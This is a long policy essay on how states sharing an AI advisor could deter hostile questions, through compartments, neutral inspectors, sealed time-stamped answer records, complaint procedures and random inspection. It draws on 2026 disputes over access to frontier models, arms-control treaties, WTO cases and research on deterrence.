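On 12 June Anthropic switched off its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. President Trump had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies, had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's reason for cutting off everyone, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model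 to US only* (2026), was that it could not reliably exclude only foreign nationals. An advisor's operator would find this easier because it would deal with a few governments and firms instead of the general public. But it might still struggle to keep answers from, say, a foreign engineer working for a member's power company.

Within days the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, were discussing access for "trusted partners". One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. OpenAI then limited the first release of a new model to the United States. Stanciuc (2026) describes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* how American policy had swung between export controls and wider access by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara in July. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos, and other European allies were openly demanding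 access.

The same month, CNBC reported that the administration was also choosing which companies and other organisations could use new models, a decision AI companies had previously made. The report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases.

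Even Britain's access was insecure. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities, until the US government had tested them first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Less than three weeks later, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If one of America's closest allies can lose access and regain it within weeks, a member sharing an AI advisor should not assume that it will still receive full answers when it most needs them.

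The criteria can be secret as well. The White House met its 1 August deadline for finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had previewed the framework to selected technology companies. More than 25 organisations, on the left and the right, signed a letter asking for its publication. They argued that secrecy favoured the biggest AI companies, because smaller and open-source developers were mostly left guessing (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports similar uncertainty over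 a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to models. An advisor's members could avoid such uncertainty by publishing the rules for joining a compartment, even if they kept all the answers secret.

Access had widened by November. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that NATO's core institutions were using its advanced cybersecurity models. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that NATO staff also built AI agents with the company's help in an exercise that month. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and that all four now have fixes. Results like these are a good reason to give allies access, but they all come from members that somebody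 else had decided to trust.

### The excluded target

The three example questions show who would benefit from reading an answer and who could read it safely.

| Question | Could read the answer with little harm to the asker | Most needs to read it, apart from the asker | Likely to be cleared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Members with no battery industry | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Grid | Close allies | Neighbours whose power would fail too | Usually |
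| Military | The asker's allies | The target | No |

A compartment works well for the battery question. A member that makes no batteries can confirm that the question is commercial. It has little use for the recipe, though it might be tempted to sell it. The compartment may work even better for the grid question. Electricity networks often cross borders, so a neighbour may have to repair its side of a line before either country is safe. The neighbour needs the list of weak points, which a gist would omit, and needs it long before an embargo would end.

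The same rule fails badly for the military question. Governments clear the states they trust, and a member is most likely to seek an advantage over a state it does not trust. The target is therefore more likely than most members to be denied the full answer. If askers could choose their own readers, they would never choose the target.

Only compartments fail in this way. Under an embargo the target gets the full answer late, and with a summary it gets the outline at once, but under a compartment it may get nothing. The asker then keeps its advantage over the target for as long as the answer is useful, however many allies have read it. The compartment can even increase the danger, because each ally also learns how to get past the target's defences.

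Deterrence by punishment would then depend on whether allies were willing to punish or expose one another. The history of intelligence alliances gives little reason to expect that they would be. Germany belongs to NATO but not to Five Eyes. In 2013 it learned from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American government contractor, that the United States had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. It is unclear whether the other Five Eyes governments knew, but none is known to have told Germany.

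### Letting an outsider in

Members outside the compartment could take turns reading restricted answers, with one outsider reading each answer. Suppose an advisor has ten members. Five of them, including the asker, are in the compartment, and the target is one of the other five. If the operator draws the outsider by lot, it will pick the target one time in five. If readers recognise 80% of hostile questions, the target will read and recognise the question only 16% of the time. In the earlier invented example, the chance of recognition had to exceed 44% to deter the asker, even if recognition ended the asker's gain.

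The chance rises to 80% if whoever the operator picks may pass the answer to the target, and always does so after recognising a hostile question. The outsider's right to pass on the answer therefore matters much more than which member the operator happens to pick. That right cannot depend on the consent of the asker or the compartment, which originator control would normally require. The outsider might still stay silent in return for a favour or because it wants to use the method itself.

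The length of each outsider's turn is also a problem. If the operator draws a new outsider for every answer, a member can split the military question into twenty parts. Each of the five outsiders would then probably read only a few parts and might not recognise the plan. If one outsider serves for six months, it can see the connections, but the asker can wait for a friendly country's turn. A reasonable compromise would be to draw an outsider at random for each series of related questions and keep its name secret until the series ends, though somebody would have to decide which questions were related.

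The outsider would also read honest answers, and one of the five might be the asker's main competitor in batteries. The members could excuse competitors from reading commercial questions, but a hostile asker would then have a reason to present its question as commercial.

### An inspector cleared for everything

A neutral inspector who may read every answer would be closer to Carnegie and Carson's vault. The inspector would belong to no compartment and could warn a target or admit it to the relevant one. This removes most of the chance involved in relying on a rotating outsider, and the asker's competitors never see the recipe.

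Giving full access to such a reader resolved a conflict over originator control in the International Criminal Court's first trial. The prosecutor had collected more than 200 documents on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, most of them from the United Nations, after promising to keep them confidential. Some might have helped Lubanga's defence, but the providers would not let even the judges read them in full. In June 2008 the judges halted the case because they could not tell whether a trial would be fair. The providers then agreed to let the judges see everything, and the trial opened in January 2009. Lubanga had the least access even though he had the most at stake, much like the target of a military question. The providers changed their minds because they faced losing the case altogether. An advisor's operator could apply similar pressure by withholding each restricted answer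 until the inspector had a copy.

Keeping an inspector neutral is harder. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence with inspectors is critical to arms control but creates risks for both sides. The UN's inspections in Iraq during the 1990s show the risk to the inspectors. Governments lent them staff and intelligence, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. At the end of that year, the Security Council replaced the inspectorate with a new one that employed its own staff. An advisor's inspectors should also work only for the advisor, and the members should probably not let any country supply more than a few of them.

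Inspectors can also lose touch with the members they serve. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, reports that specialists had spent a decade changing how the IAEA checks on nuclear activities without explaining the changes to its member states. Members that cannot read the answers have to rely on the inspector's methods, so they should at least know what those methods are. They could also test the inspector by having the operator add invented hostile questions to the log and counting how many the inspector reported.

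### A right to be told

The most direct fix is to give the target a right to the answer, even if the target is outside the compartment. American intelligence agencies already have a similar but limited duty. Under a 2015 directive, an agency that learns of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap somebody must warn the intended victim, even if the victim is a foreigner. The agency may withhold the warning if giving it would endanger its sources or operations too much. The duty covers people and not military secrets, but it shows that an agency can owe a warning to somebody it would never clear to read its reports.

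In March 2024 the United States warned even Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. A warning without sources can be enough when people trust the sender. National Intelligence University (2024), for example, describes companies that prepared evacuation routes out of Ukraine, found alternative suppliers and worked together on cyber defence. But the members of a shared advisor that most need a warning may trust the other members about as much as Russia trusts the United States. The operator should therefore send the target the answer itself, so that a government that doubts a warning about its radar can test the radar.

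The members would have to define the right carefully, because an honest question may also name another member. If A asks how B would be most likely to attack it, the answer is a list of A's own weaknesses, which B above all should not read. The right should therefore belong to the member whose weaknesses the answer describes, not to every member it mentions. If the answer describes weaknesses in both B and C, each should get only its own part. The inspector would have to decide who gets what, since the asker cannot and the target does not yet know the answer exists.

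Even this definition does not settle every case. Suppose A asks how to shoot down B's missiles. A may only want to protect its cities, but the answer describes a flaw in B's weapons, so B would have a right to read it. B could then correct the flaw, leaving A less safe than if B had never learned of the question. But if the inspector kept the answer from B, A might use it to make B's missiles useless and then attack without fear of retaliation. The members could tell the inspector which risk to accept, or they could bar the advisor from answering questions about one another's weapons.

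## The case for keeping answers sealed until there is a dispute

Embargoes, summaries and compartments all expose honest answers along with hostile ones, whereas opening answers only when there is a dispute exposes just those that another member has grounds to complain about.

The argument for this rule is that most questions would probably resemble the battery question, and their answers would harm nobody. In the earlier invented example, an honest asker lost 54 if the operator published the battery answer at once, and 18 under a 12-month embargo. If complaints led the operator to publish one in fifty honest askers' answers, the average loss would be about 1.

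A hostile asker would still have a reason to hold back, because it could not know which answers would stay sealed. Even years later, a defector might describe its plan or a satellite might photograph its new aircraft, and the record would still be there to unseal.

How much this restrains the asker depends on how likely a complaint is. In the same example, asking the military question stopped being worthwhile once the chance of recognition exceeded 44%, if recognition came at once and ended the asker's gain. If an examiner recognises 90% of the hostile answers it opens, about half of all hostile questions would have to draw a complaint to reach that threshold. If complaints came a year late, the asker would already have made half its gain, and the penalty, discounted by 2% a month as before, would count for about a fifth less. About three-quarters of hostile questions would then have to draw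 a complaint.

### From a sealed record to an opened answer

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member government with a complaint against another may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that member's territory, and international inspectors go there at short notice. In an equivalent procedure for a shared AI advisor, an examiner would open part of the answer record.

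The operator could first seal the record by encrypting each answer on delivery and dividing the key among five trustees, any three of whom could open it together. No single trustee could then read an answer or block a proper complaint. The members would have to choose the five carefully, since three trustees from allied countries could together read any answer.

A seal is useful only if the record is complete. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter addresses a similar problem with secret treaties. Governments must register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, and may not invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body. An advisor's members could likewise refuse to consider any answer missing from the record. This would encourage a company to log its battery question, because it might later need to prove when it had the idea. It would not affect a government that had asked how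 to cross its neighbour's border unseen, since it would never want to cite the answer. Enforcement of the UN rule has also been mild. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated minutes signed by Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement, although Qatar had registered them only six months after the signing. The operator should therefore log every exchange automatically.

Next, a member complains. Article IX requires the complaining state to provide the information behind its concern and to avoid unfounded requests. An advisor's members could require evidence from outside the record, such as an intercepted message or a product that closely resembles a secret design. The standard should be fairly low, like the one for unmasking taxpayers suspected of undue influence. The best evidence is in the sealed answer, and a member that could already prove what its neighbour had asked would hardly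 need to open the record.

Somebody must decide whether a complaint goes ahead. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither side in the dispute may vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of the 51 members of its council approve it. The convention's default would suit an advisor better because it makes it harder for members to protect a friend. In a group of ten with equal votes, all eight members outside the dispute would have to agree to block a complaint. Under the voting shares in MacAskill's plan, the United States could not block one by itself.

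If the complaint goes ahead, a neutral examiner reads the relevant answers before the complainant sees anything. The examiner should then report only whether it found a hostile question, not whether A had asked about the subject at all. Learning that A had never asked about B's radar, for example, would be useful to B, and B could learn a great deal about A's plans by complaining about one subject after another.

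If the examiner finds a hostile question, the target should get the part of the answer that describes its own weaknesses, and the other members should learn who asked and why. If the question was innocent, the complainant should get only the finding.

Finally, the members need a penalty for complaints made just to fish for useful information. Under Article IX, the Executive Council reviews whether a state has abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost. A rich government might gladly pay that to see a rival's secrets. A rule letting the examiner read the complainant's own questions on the same subject would probably deter it more. But the members should penalise only complaints made in bad faith, since honest complaints will often be wrong when the complainant cannot see the answer beforehand.

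### When a party withholds the evidence

The most common reason for resisting such a procedure is commercial secrecy. In the late 1990s Brazil, home of the aircraft maker Embraer, complained to the WTO that Canada was illegally subsidising exports by Embraer's rival Bombardier. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for details of a state lender's financing for an American airline that was buying Canadian jets. Canada withheld them, partly on the grounds that the panel's confidentiality procedures did not protect business information well enough. The panel then rejected Brazil's claim about that sale for lack of evidence.

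Brazil appealed, and in August 1999 the WTO Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to answer the panel's request. It also said that a panel may infer from a refusal that the missing evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn this inference itself, but it did not overturn the panel's decision. Brazil had to bring a second complaint, and in January 2002 another panel found that some of Canada's financing for regional jets was illegal.

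A member using a shared advisor could not use Canada's tactic to hide the answer, because the operator would already have it. It could still refuse to explain why it had asked or what it had done with the answer. If it did, the examiner should be free to draw the inference that the first panel declined to draw. Otherwise, hostile askers would plead commercial secrecy.

WTO panels have since tightened their protection of business secrets. In the dispute between the United States and the European Union over Airbus subsidies, the panel kept the most sensitive information on offline computers in secure rooms. Only approved people who did not work for the aircraft makers could read it. The panel blanked out confidential figures in its published report.

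This arrangement would work for a complaint about batteries. If B believed that A's new material came from B's unpublished research, B's outside lawyers and an independent chemist could read the answer, while B's engineers could not. For a complaint about radar, it would be much harder to find a reader who understood the answer but would not use it, since most people who know B's radar well enough work for B's armed forces.

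### An inspection that nobody has requested

The OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

States have had plenty of cause to request a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020) notes in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attribute about 98% of them to the government. In April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

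The OPCW's explanation is that the procedure dates from a different security and political environment. States have preferred to ask for missions designed for the occasion, which have gone to Syria, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere. Other reasons seem likely too. A government that accuses another has to give its evidence, which may reveal a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim innocence. The accused government can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's sites.

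An advisor's members would have the same worries about revealing spies and about retaliation, but less reason to fear that the examiner would find nothing. A suspect can clean up a building before inspectors arrive. Greengarden describes an ordinary inspection of the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which the OPCW announced on 19 January 2017 and planned for 29 January. The Syrian government postponed it on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February. They reported nothing suspicious, but Greengarden suspects that Syria had used the time to move or hide chlorine. A challenge inspection allows much less time. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, though it can then take up to 108 hours to let the team onto the site. A suspect could not remove anything from a tamper-evident answer record, however long it delayed.

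The convention also shows how inspectors can look for a violation without learning every other secret on the site. Under its rules on "managed access", the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove unrelated papers and log off its computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. But an asker with similar rights over an answer would cover the incriminating passage. So the examiner should read the whole answer, and the asker should be able to request deletions only from what the complainant sees.

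Governments do use a milder procedure in the same article, under which one state can ask the Executive Council to get an explanation from another within ten days. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent such a request about Russia on 5 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Russia replied on 13 March, and France wrote again on 4 May. In chemical disarmament, other states often have no way to check such a reply. With an advisor, the examiner could compare it with the record. A member could ask a neighbour to explain its interest in the member's radar without making a formal accusation, and the neighbour would risk the others catching it if it lied.

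No one has requested a challenge inspection in 28 years, and we cannot tell from that whether the threat of one deterred anyone. Some governments may have given up chemical weapons partly because they feared an inspection, but Syria's government evidently did not. If no member sharing an advisor ever complained, the members would be just as unsure whether hostile questions had never been asked or people had been afraid to object to them.

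### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute in September 2026 shows how much a sealed record might settle between parties willing to complain. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started work.

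Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had been using AI on closely related problems. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product, and according to Scientific American they had thought their prompts were private.

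Buckmaster asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that they told him the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI's choice of method also made him suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem by adding an outside force. He said that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

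OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It had given different groups of agents every official version of the problem, including the two that allow an outside force, so it did not need Buckmaster's drafts to suggest using one. Its result on the Euler equations used no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Any similarity could also have an innocent explanation, because Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

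The company was less consistent about its training data. On 8 September it said that nobody had accessed the two mathematicians' specific data, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough on the Euler equations, but the pair had been working on the project for most of a year.

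If both sides had kept sealed, time-stamped records, a neutral examiner could have settled several of these points without showing either side the other's unpublished work. The records would have shown when Buckmaster first wrote down each idea, whether anyone at OpenAI had opened his sessions, and whether OpenAI's staff had steered the agents towards his method. OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts, but they would have had to trust it to leave none out. If the company had also logged its training data, the examiner could have checked whether the older sessions were in it.

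Other points would have stayed open. A rumour passed on in conversation leaves no trace in a log. Finding one of Buckmaster's drafts in the training data would not have shown that the proof drew on it, because nobody can reliably trace an idea in a model's output to a single training document. OpenAI could train a second model without the draft and see whether it found the same proof, but that would be very expensive, and a single success or failure would prove little because a search by thousands of agents can turn out differently each time. Mathematicians would also still have to decide how much credit an early idea deserves. The anonymous newsletter Popular AI (2026) similarly argues in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that a correct proof does not establish who supplied the decisive idea.

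A shared advisor could cause the same suspicion among its members. If the operator trained the system on their questions, one member's secret might appear in another's answer even if nobody had opened the record. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on its business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. The members should ban such training in their founding agreement, and the operator should log what it trains on so that an examiner can check.

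### The victim that does not know

Buckmaster could raise his concerns because OpenAI told him about its proof two days before publishing it. A company that suspects a rival of copying its battery can buy one and take it apart. But the military question is deliberately about an advantage that the target will not detect. The target cannot complain about a question it has never heard of, and it may not suspect anything until the asker's aircraft have crossed its border.

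The main objection to dispute-triggered opening is serious. Complaints will mostly concern visible harms, which are largely commercial. A member planning a surprise attack could reasonably put the chance of a timely complaint at 10%. If the examiner recognises 90% of hostile answers, that member would face a 9% chance of recognition, far below the 44% needed to deter it.

Members could improve those odds by pooling weak suspicions. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, in *Information Escrows* (2012), propose a way to do this for people who are afraid to speak first. Someone could, for example, leave an allegation of sexual harassment with a trusted intermediary, who would pass it on only if someone else accused the same person. An advisor's examiner could hold members' suspicions in the same way. One member might have noticed test flights near a border, and another unusual purchases of radar parts.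 Neither would risk angering a powerful neighbour over so little, but together the two reports might justify opening the record.

The escrow might lead a member that would otherwise have complained at once to wait for a second report that never comes. Two allies could also lodge matching suspicions just to get the answers unsealed and search them for wrongdoing. And the escrow helps only if somebody has noticed something suspicious.

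A standing complaint would help a victim that had noticed nothing. Each member could file a sealed list of the systems it wanted to protect, and software would compare every new question with the lists and send any match to the examiner. The member would not have to reveal its weak points, or even know them, because an entry such as "our air defences" would be enough. But broad entries would match many innocent questions, and an asker could avoid a match by asking about weather and radio instead. The software would also process every question, which weakens the promise that answers stay sealed, even if no person reads most of them.

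### Opening answers at random

Neutral inspectors could instead open some answers at random, without waiting for a complaint. The asker could not avoid selection by keeping its target unaware or by rewording its question. Random selection would also imply no suspicion, so an honest member would have no reason to take offence.

The difficulty is that inspectors would have to open a large share of the answers. If they recognise 90% of the hostile questions they read, the chance of catching one is 0.9 times the share of answers they open. To raise that chance above the 44% threshold, they must open about 49% of all answers to members' questions. If catching a hostile question leads to punishment but does not end the asker's gain, the threshold is 80% and they must open almost 90%.

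A heavier penalty would allow fewer inspections. In the invented example, the penalty would have to rise about eightfold, from 60 to about 485, for the inspectors to open only one answer in ten. Members could easily raise a small fine that much, but if their worst punishment is already expulsion and economic sanctions, they may have nothing eight times worse to threaten.

A hostile plan that needs several questions is easier to catch. If it takes five, each recognisable on its own, inspectors who open about one answer in eight have a better than 44% chance of recognising at least one. Members would respond by making their questions look more innocent. If the plan took twenty questions and an inspector had only a 1% chance of recognising each, inspectors who read all twenty separately would catch the plan 18% of the time. The inspectors should therefore draw whole series of related questions,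 as with the rotating outsider in a compartment.

Inspectors could also concentrate on suspicious answers. Suppose an AI filter flags a fifth of all answers, including 80% of the answers to hostile questions. If inspectors read every flagged answer and recognise 90% of the hostile questions among them, they would catch 72% of all hostile questions while opening only 20% of answers. That result depends on askers not knowing how the filter works. A member with its own capable model could rewrite a question until a similar filter no longer flagged it, so inspectors would still need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

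False alarms matter more when inspectors read many innocent answers. Suppose members ask 1,000 questions, 10 of them hostile, and inspectors open half. If they recognise 90% of the hostile ones they read and misjudge 2% of the honest ones, they will accuse about 14 askers, about 10 of them wrongly. An inspector's suspicion should therefore start the complaint procedure but never trigger a punishment by itself.

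The inspectors must also keep secret which answers they have drawn. If a government learned that they had passed over its military question, it could go ahead knowing that only a complaint could expose it. For the same reason, the inspectors should sometimes go back to older answers.

Opening half the record to inspectors alone would expose honest members far less than publishing half of it. If one opened answer in twenty leaked on the first day, the battery company's average loss would be a little over 1, compared with 18 under the 12-month embargo. For the grid question, though, a single leak could be disastrous, and a government would have to assume a 50% chance that an inspector would read its list of weak points.

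Letting inspectors read half of all answers is already close to clearing them for everything, and an inspector with full clearance would catch almost twice as many hostile questions. The best reason to stop at half is that a spy among the inspectors would have less to steal. The members could limit that loss more effectively by dividing the record among ten inspectors, each able to open a tenth of the series of related questions and none of the rest.

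## Does deterrence survive delay and a smaller audience?

Dividing the answer record into compartments, one for each of ten inspectors, limits what a spy could steal, but it also means that only one inspector can notice any given hostile question. Sealed records also reduce the number of readers, while an embargo makes readers wait. Supporters of an embargo therefore have to assume that a government will fear exposure a year away, while supporters of compartments have to assume that it will fear exposure to a handful of readers.

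Nobody has tested whether deterrence survives delay or a smaller audience among states that share an AI advisor. Criminologists and game theorists have studied delay in other settings. The best evidence on audience size comes from company taxation in Europe, where governments first sent reports on multinationals only to tax authorities and later decided to publish them.

### Certainty, severity and speed

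In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that punishment deters best when it is certain and prompt, and that it need not be cruel. Modern research, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed in 2013, mostly supports him on certainty. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

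Nagin's *Deterrence*, a later restatement, reviews studies in which longer sentences seem to deter little additional crime. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a drop in offending in Florida at the age of 18, when young people come under the harsher adult courts, and found almost none. More police on the street make a clearer difference. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, rose less. In an American experiment, roughly doubling patrols in high-crime places cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

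In Nagin's account, the certainty of punishment depends on the police catching someone, a prosecutor bringing charges and a court convicting. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first step. Arrest can do harm in itself, because friends and employers hear of it. But being caught deters people only if some unpleasant consequence follows. In an experiment with people who owed court fines, the threat of a short time in jail gave them a strong reason to pay.

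This matters for the earlier model, in which a heavier penalty can make up for a smaller chance of recognition. In that model, opening one answer in ten with a penalty about eight times heavier deters about as well as opening half. A penalty five times heavier would not be enough, because an asker caught less often also keeps its gain more often. If governments respond to risk even somewhat as people do, rare inspections with a heavy penalty would deter less than frequent ones with a lighter penalty. Nagin also thinks that police deter mainly by being present where a crime might happen, rather than by catching offenders later. The closest equivalent for a shared advisor would be an inspector who reads each answer before the asker gets it.

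Nagin reports much less research on the speed of punishment, partly because speed is hard to measure. Theory also doesn't settle whether faster punishment deters more. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing prison might reasonably want to get it over with.

A probation programme in Hawaii had early success, but this could not show that the speed of punishment was responsible, because the programme also made punishment more certain and changed its severity. Judges responded to each missed appointment or failed drug test with a prompt but short jail term. NIJ reported on a trial with 493 people in which, after a year, those in the programme were 55% less likely than the control group to be arrested for a new crime. For a while, this made speed seem very important, but other places copied the programme with less success. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair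 supervision programs* (Pattavina, Long and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 evaluations and found a statistically significant but very small effect on reoffending.

### Late speeding tickets

In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) separated the speed of punishment from its other features. They used automatic cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague, that recorded every passing car, speeding or not. When the system began, missing permits and a backlog delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later, the town let the researchers randomise the order in which staff processed tickets, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks.

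A speeding ticket made drivers 34% to 44% less likely to speed again, and the effect lasted. Drivers who got their tickets late slowed down just as much as those who got them promptly. Economists and criminologists whom Dušek and Traxler surveyed had expected delay to weaken the effect.

The share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7% to 9% when their tickets went out four or more weeks after the offence. Dušek and Traxler think drivers took a slow ticket as a sign that the town would also be slow to pursue unpaid fines. If an advisor's operator kept missing its publication dates, members might likewise doubt that penalties would follow.

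The speeding result favours an embargo, but only for deterrence by punishment. A three-month delay gives a hostile asker three more months to use the answer, whereas a driver gains nothing more from the original offence when the ticket comes late. If delay did not reduce the expected penalty at all, the break-even embargo in the earlier invented example would rise from about 17 months to 24.

In Dušek and Traxler's study, drivers kept speeding until their first ticket came. Under a year's embargo, a member could ask a second and a third hostile question before anyone had read the first. The study also measured how people behave after a punishment, whereas the members sharing an advisor mainly want to discourage the first hostile question.

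None of these studies concerned states. The people in them faced an authority far stronger than themselves, and the fine or arrest followed more or less automatically. In a group of states, the other members may know who broke a rule and still do nothing, as the unused challenge inspections for chemical weapons suggest. The finding that certainty matters more than severity probably applies to states only if "certainty" includes the chance that somebody will act. The finding on speed applies even less well, because a minister who expects to leave office within the year may not care what the operator publishes afterwards.

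### When late information helps cooperation

Game theory offers another argument for delay. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who deal with each other repeatedly and are tempted to cheat. If each can see exactly what the other has done, faster reports make it easier to cooperate. But if they see only unreliable signs of cheating and are patient enough, they can sustain more cooperation when reports arrive late and in batches.

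An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a member looks suspicious in 20% of the months when it behaves well and 60% of the months when it cheats, and gains 4 from each month of cheating.

| When the others review | When they punish | Penalty needed to deter | Cost to an honest member per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | After any suspicious month | 10 | 2 |
| Every two months | If both months look suspicious | 50 | 1 |
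| Every year | After five or more suspicious months | About 90 | About 0.5 |

With monthly reviews, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so a penalty of 10 cancels the gain of 4. But the others also punish an honest member in one month out of five, so it loses 2 a month on average. If they wait for two months and punish only when both look bad, an honest member faces a 4% chance of punishment. Cheating in one of the two months raises that to 12%. The penalty must then be 50 to cancel the gain, but the honest member loses only 2 every two months on average. A yearly review reduces this loss further because a few unlucky months no longer matter.

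The advantage depends on several conditions, including a much heavier penalty. In the theory, that penalty is usually the loss of future cooperation, so it deters only partners patient enough to care about the future. If the worst penalty available to members were 60, as in the earlier model, they could use the two-month review but not the yearly one.

A cheat also must not find out partway through the review period how its record looks. Under the yearly review, a member that knew at the end of August that it had no suspicious months could cheat from September to December without risk, because four suspicious months are too few for punishment. The partnership has to continue as well, so the theory gives no reason to delay a report about a member that could win everything with one answer.

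A shared advisor only partly fits these conditions. The answer record would show almost perfectly who asked what, and it is better to get such accurate information sooner. But readers might misjudge the purpose of a question. Reading a year of one member's questions together could reveal a hostile plan spread over twenty of them, and could stop a neighbour from making an accusation over a single odd one. This is a reason to delay accusations, but not to delay reading. Inspectors could read every answer on the day the asker received it and tell nobody how the record looked until they gave their verdict, normally once a year. They would have to make an exception for an urgent danger to another member.

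Game theorists have also found that a delay does less harm when it has a known limit. Everyone can then wait to react until all have the same reports, which has much the same effect as being a little less patient. If some reports may never arrive, waiting solves only part of the problem. This is another reason to give every embargo a final date.

The result also held up poorly in a laboratory. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, paired people in a game in which each earned 15 points per period if both cooperated and 2 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 20 and the partner got nothing. Players saw only a line on a screen, not each other's choices. The line went up three-quarters of the time if both cooperated and half the time otherwise.

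In one version the line moved in real time, and in another the players saw its movements only every 15 seconds. A period lasted 0.15 seconds, so each update covered 100 periods. According to the theory, a pair could earn at most 20 points per period without the delay, but more than 29 with it. In fact, the players with delayed information cooperated less and earned significantly less. Letting players tell each other their strategies helped in both versions.

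Matches lasted less than two minutes on average, so they are not much like relations between governments, which have time and advisers to work out a complicated strategy. Evdokimov and Rahman point to a longer-lasting example, the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways in the late nineteenth century. Its members had a lot of money at stake and plenty of reason to doubt each other, and they chose to publish shipping statistics every week so that they could check on one another.

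### Private and public tax reports

Since 2016, multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million have had to report their revenue, profit, tax and number of employees in each country where they operate. In the European Union and many other countries, they send these country-by-country reports to a tax authority, which shares them privately with the authorities of the other countries concerned. The reports are meant to discourage firms from moving profits on paper to tax havens. Researchers usually measure the effect by the effective tax rate, the tax a firm pays as a share of its profit. A low rate often indicates avoidance, though it can have innocent causes.

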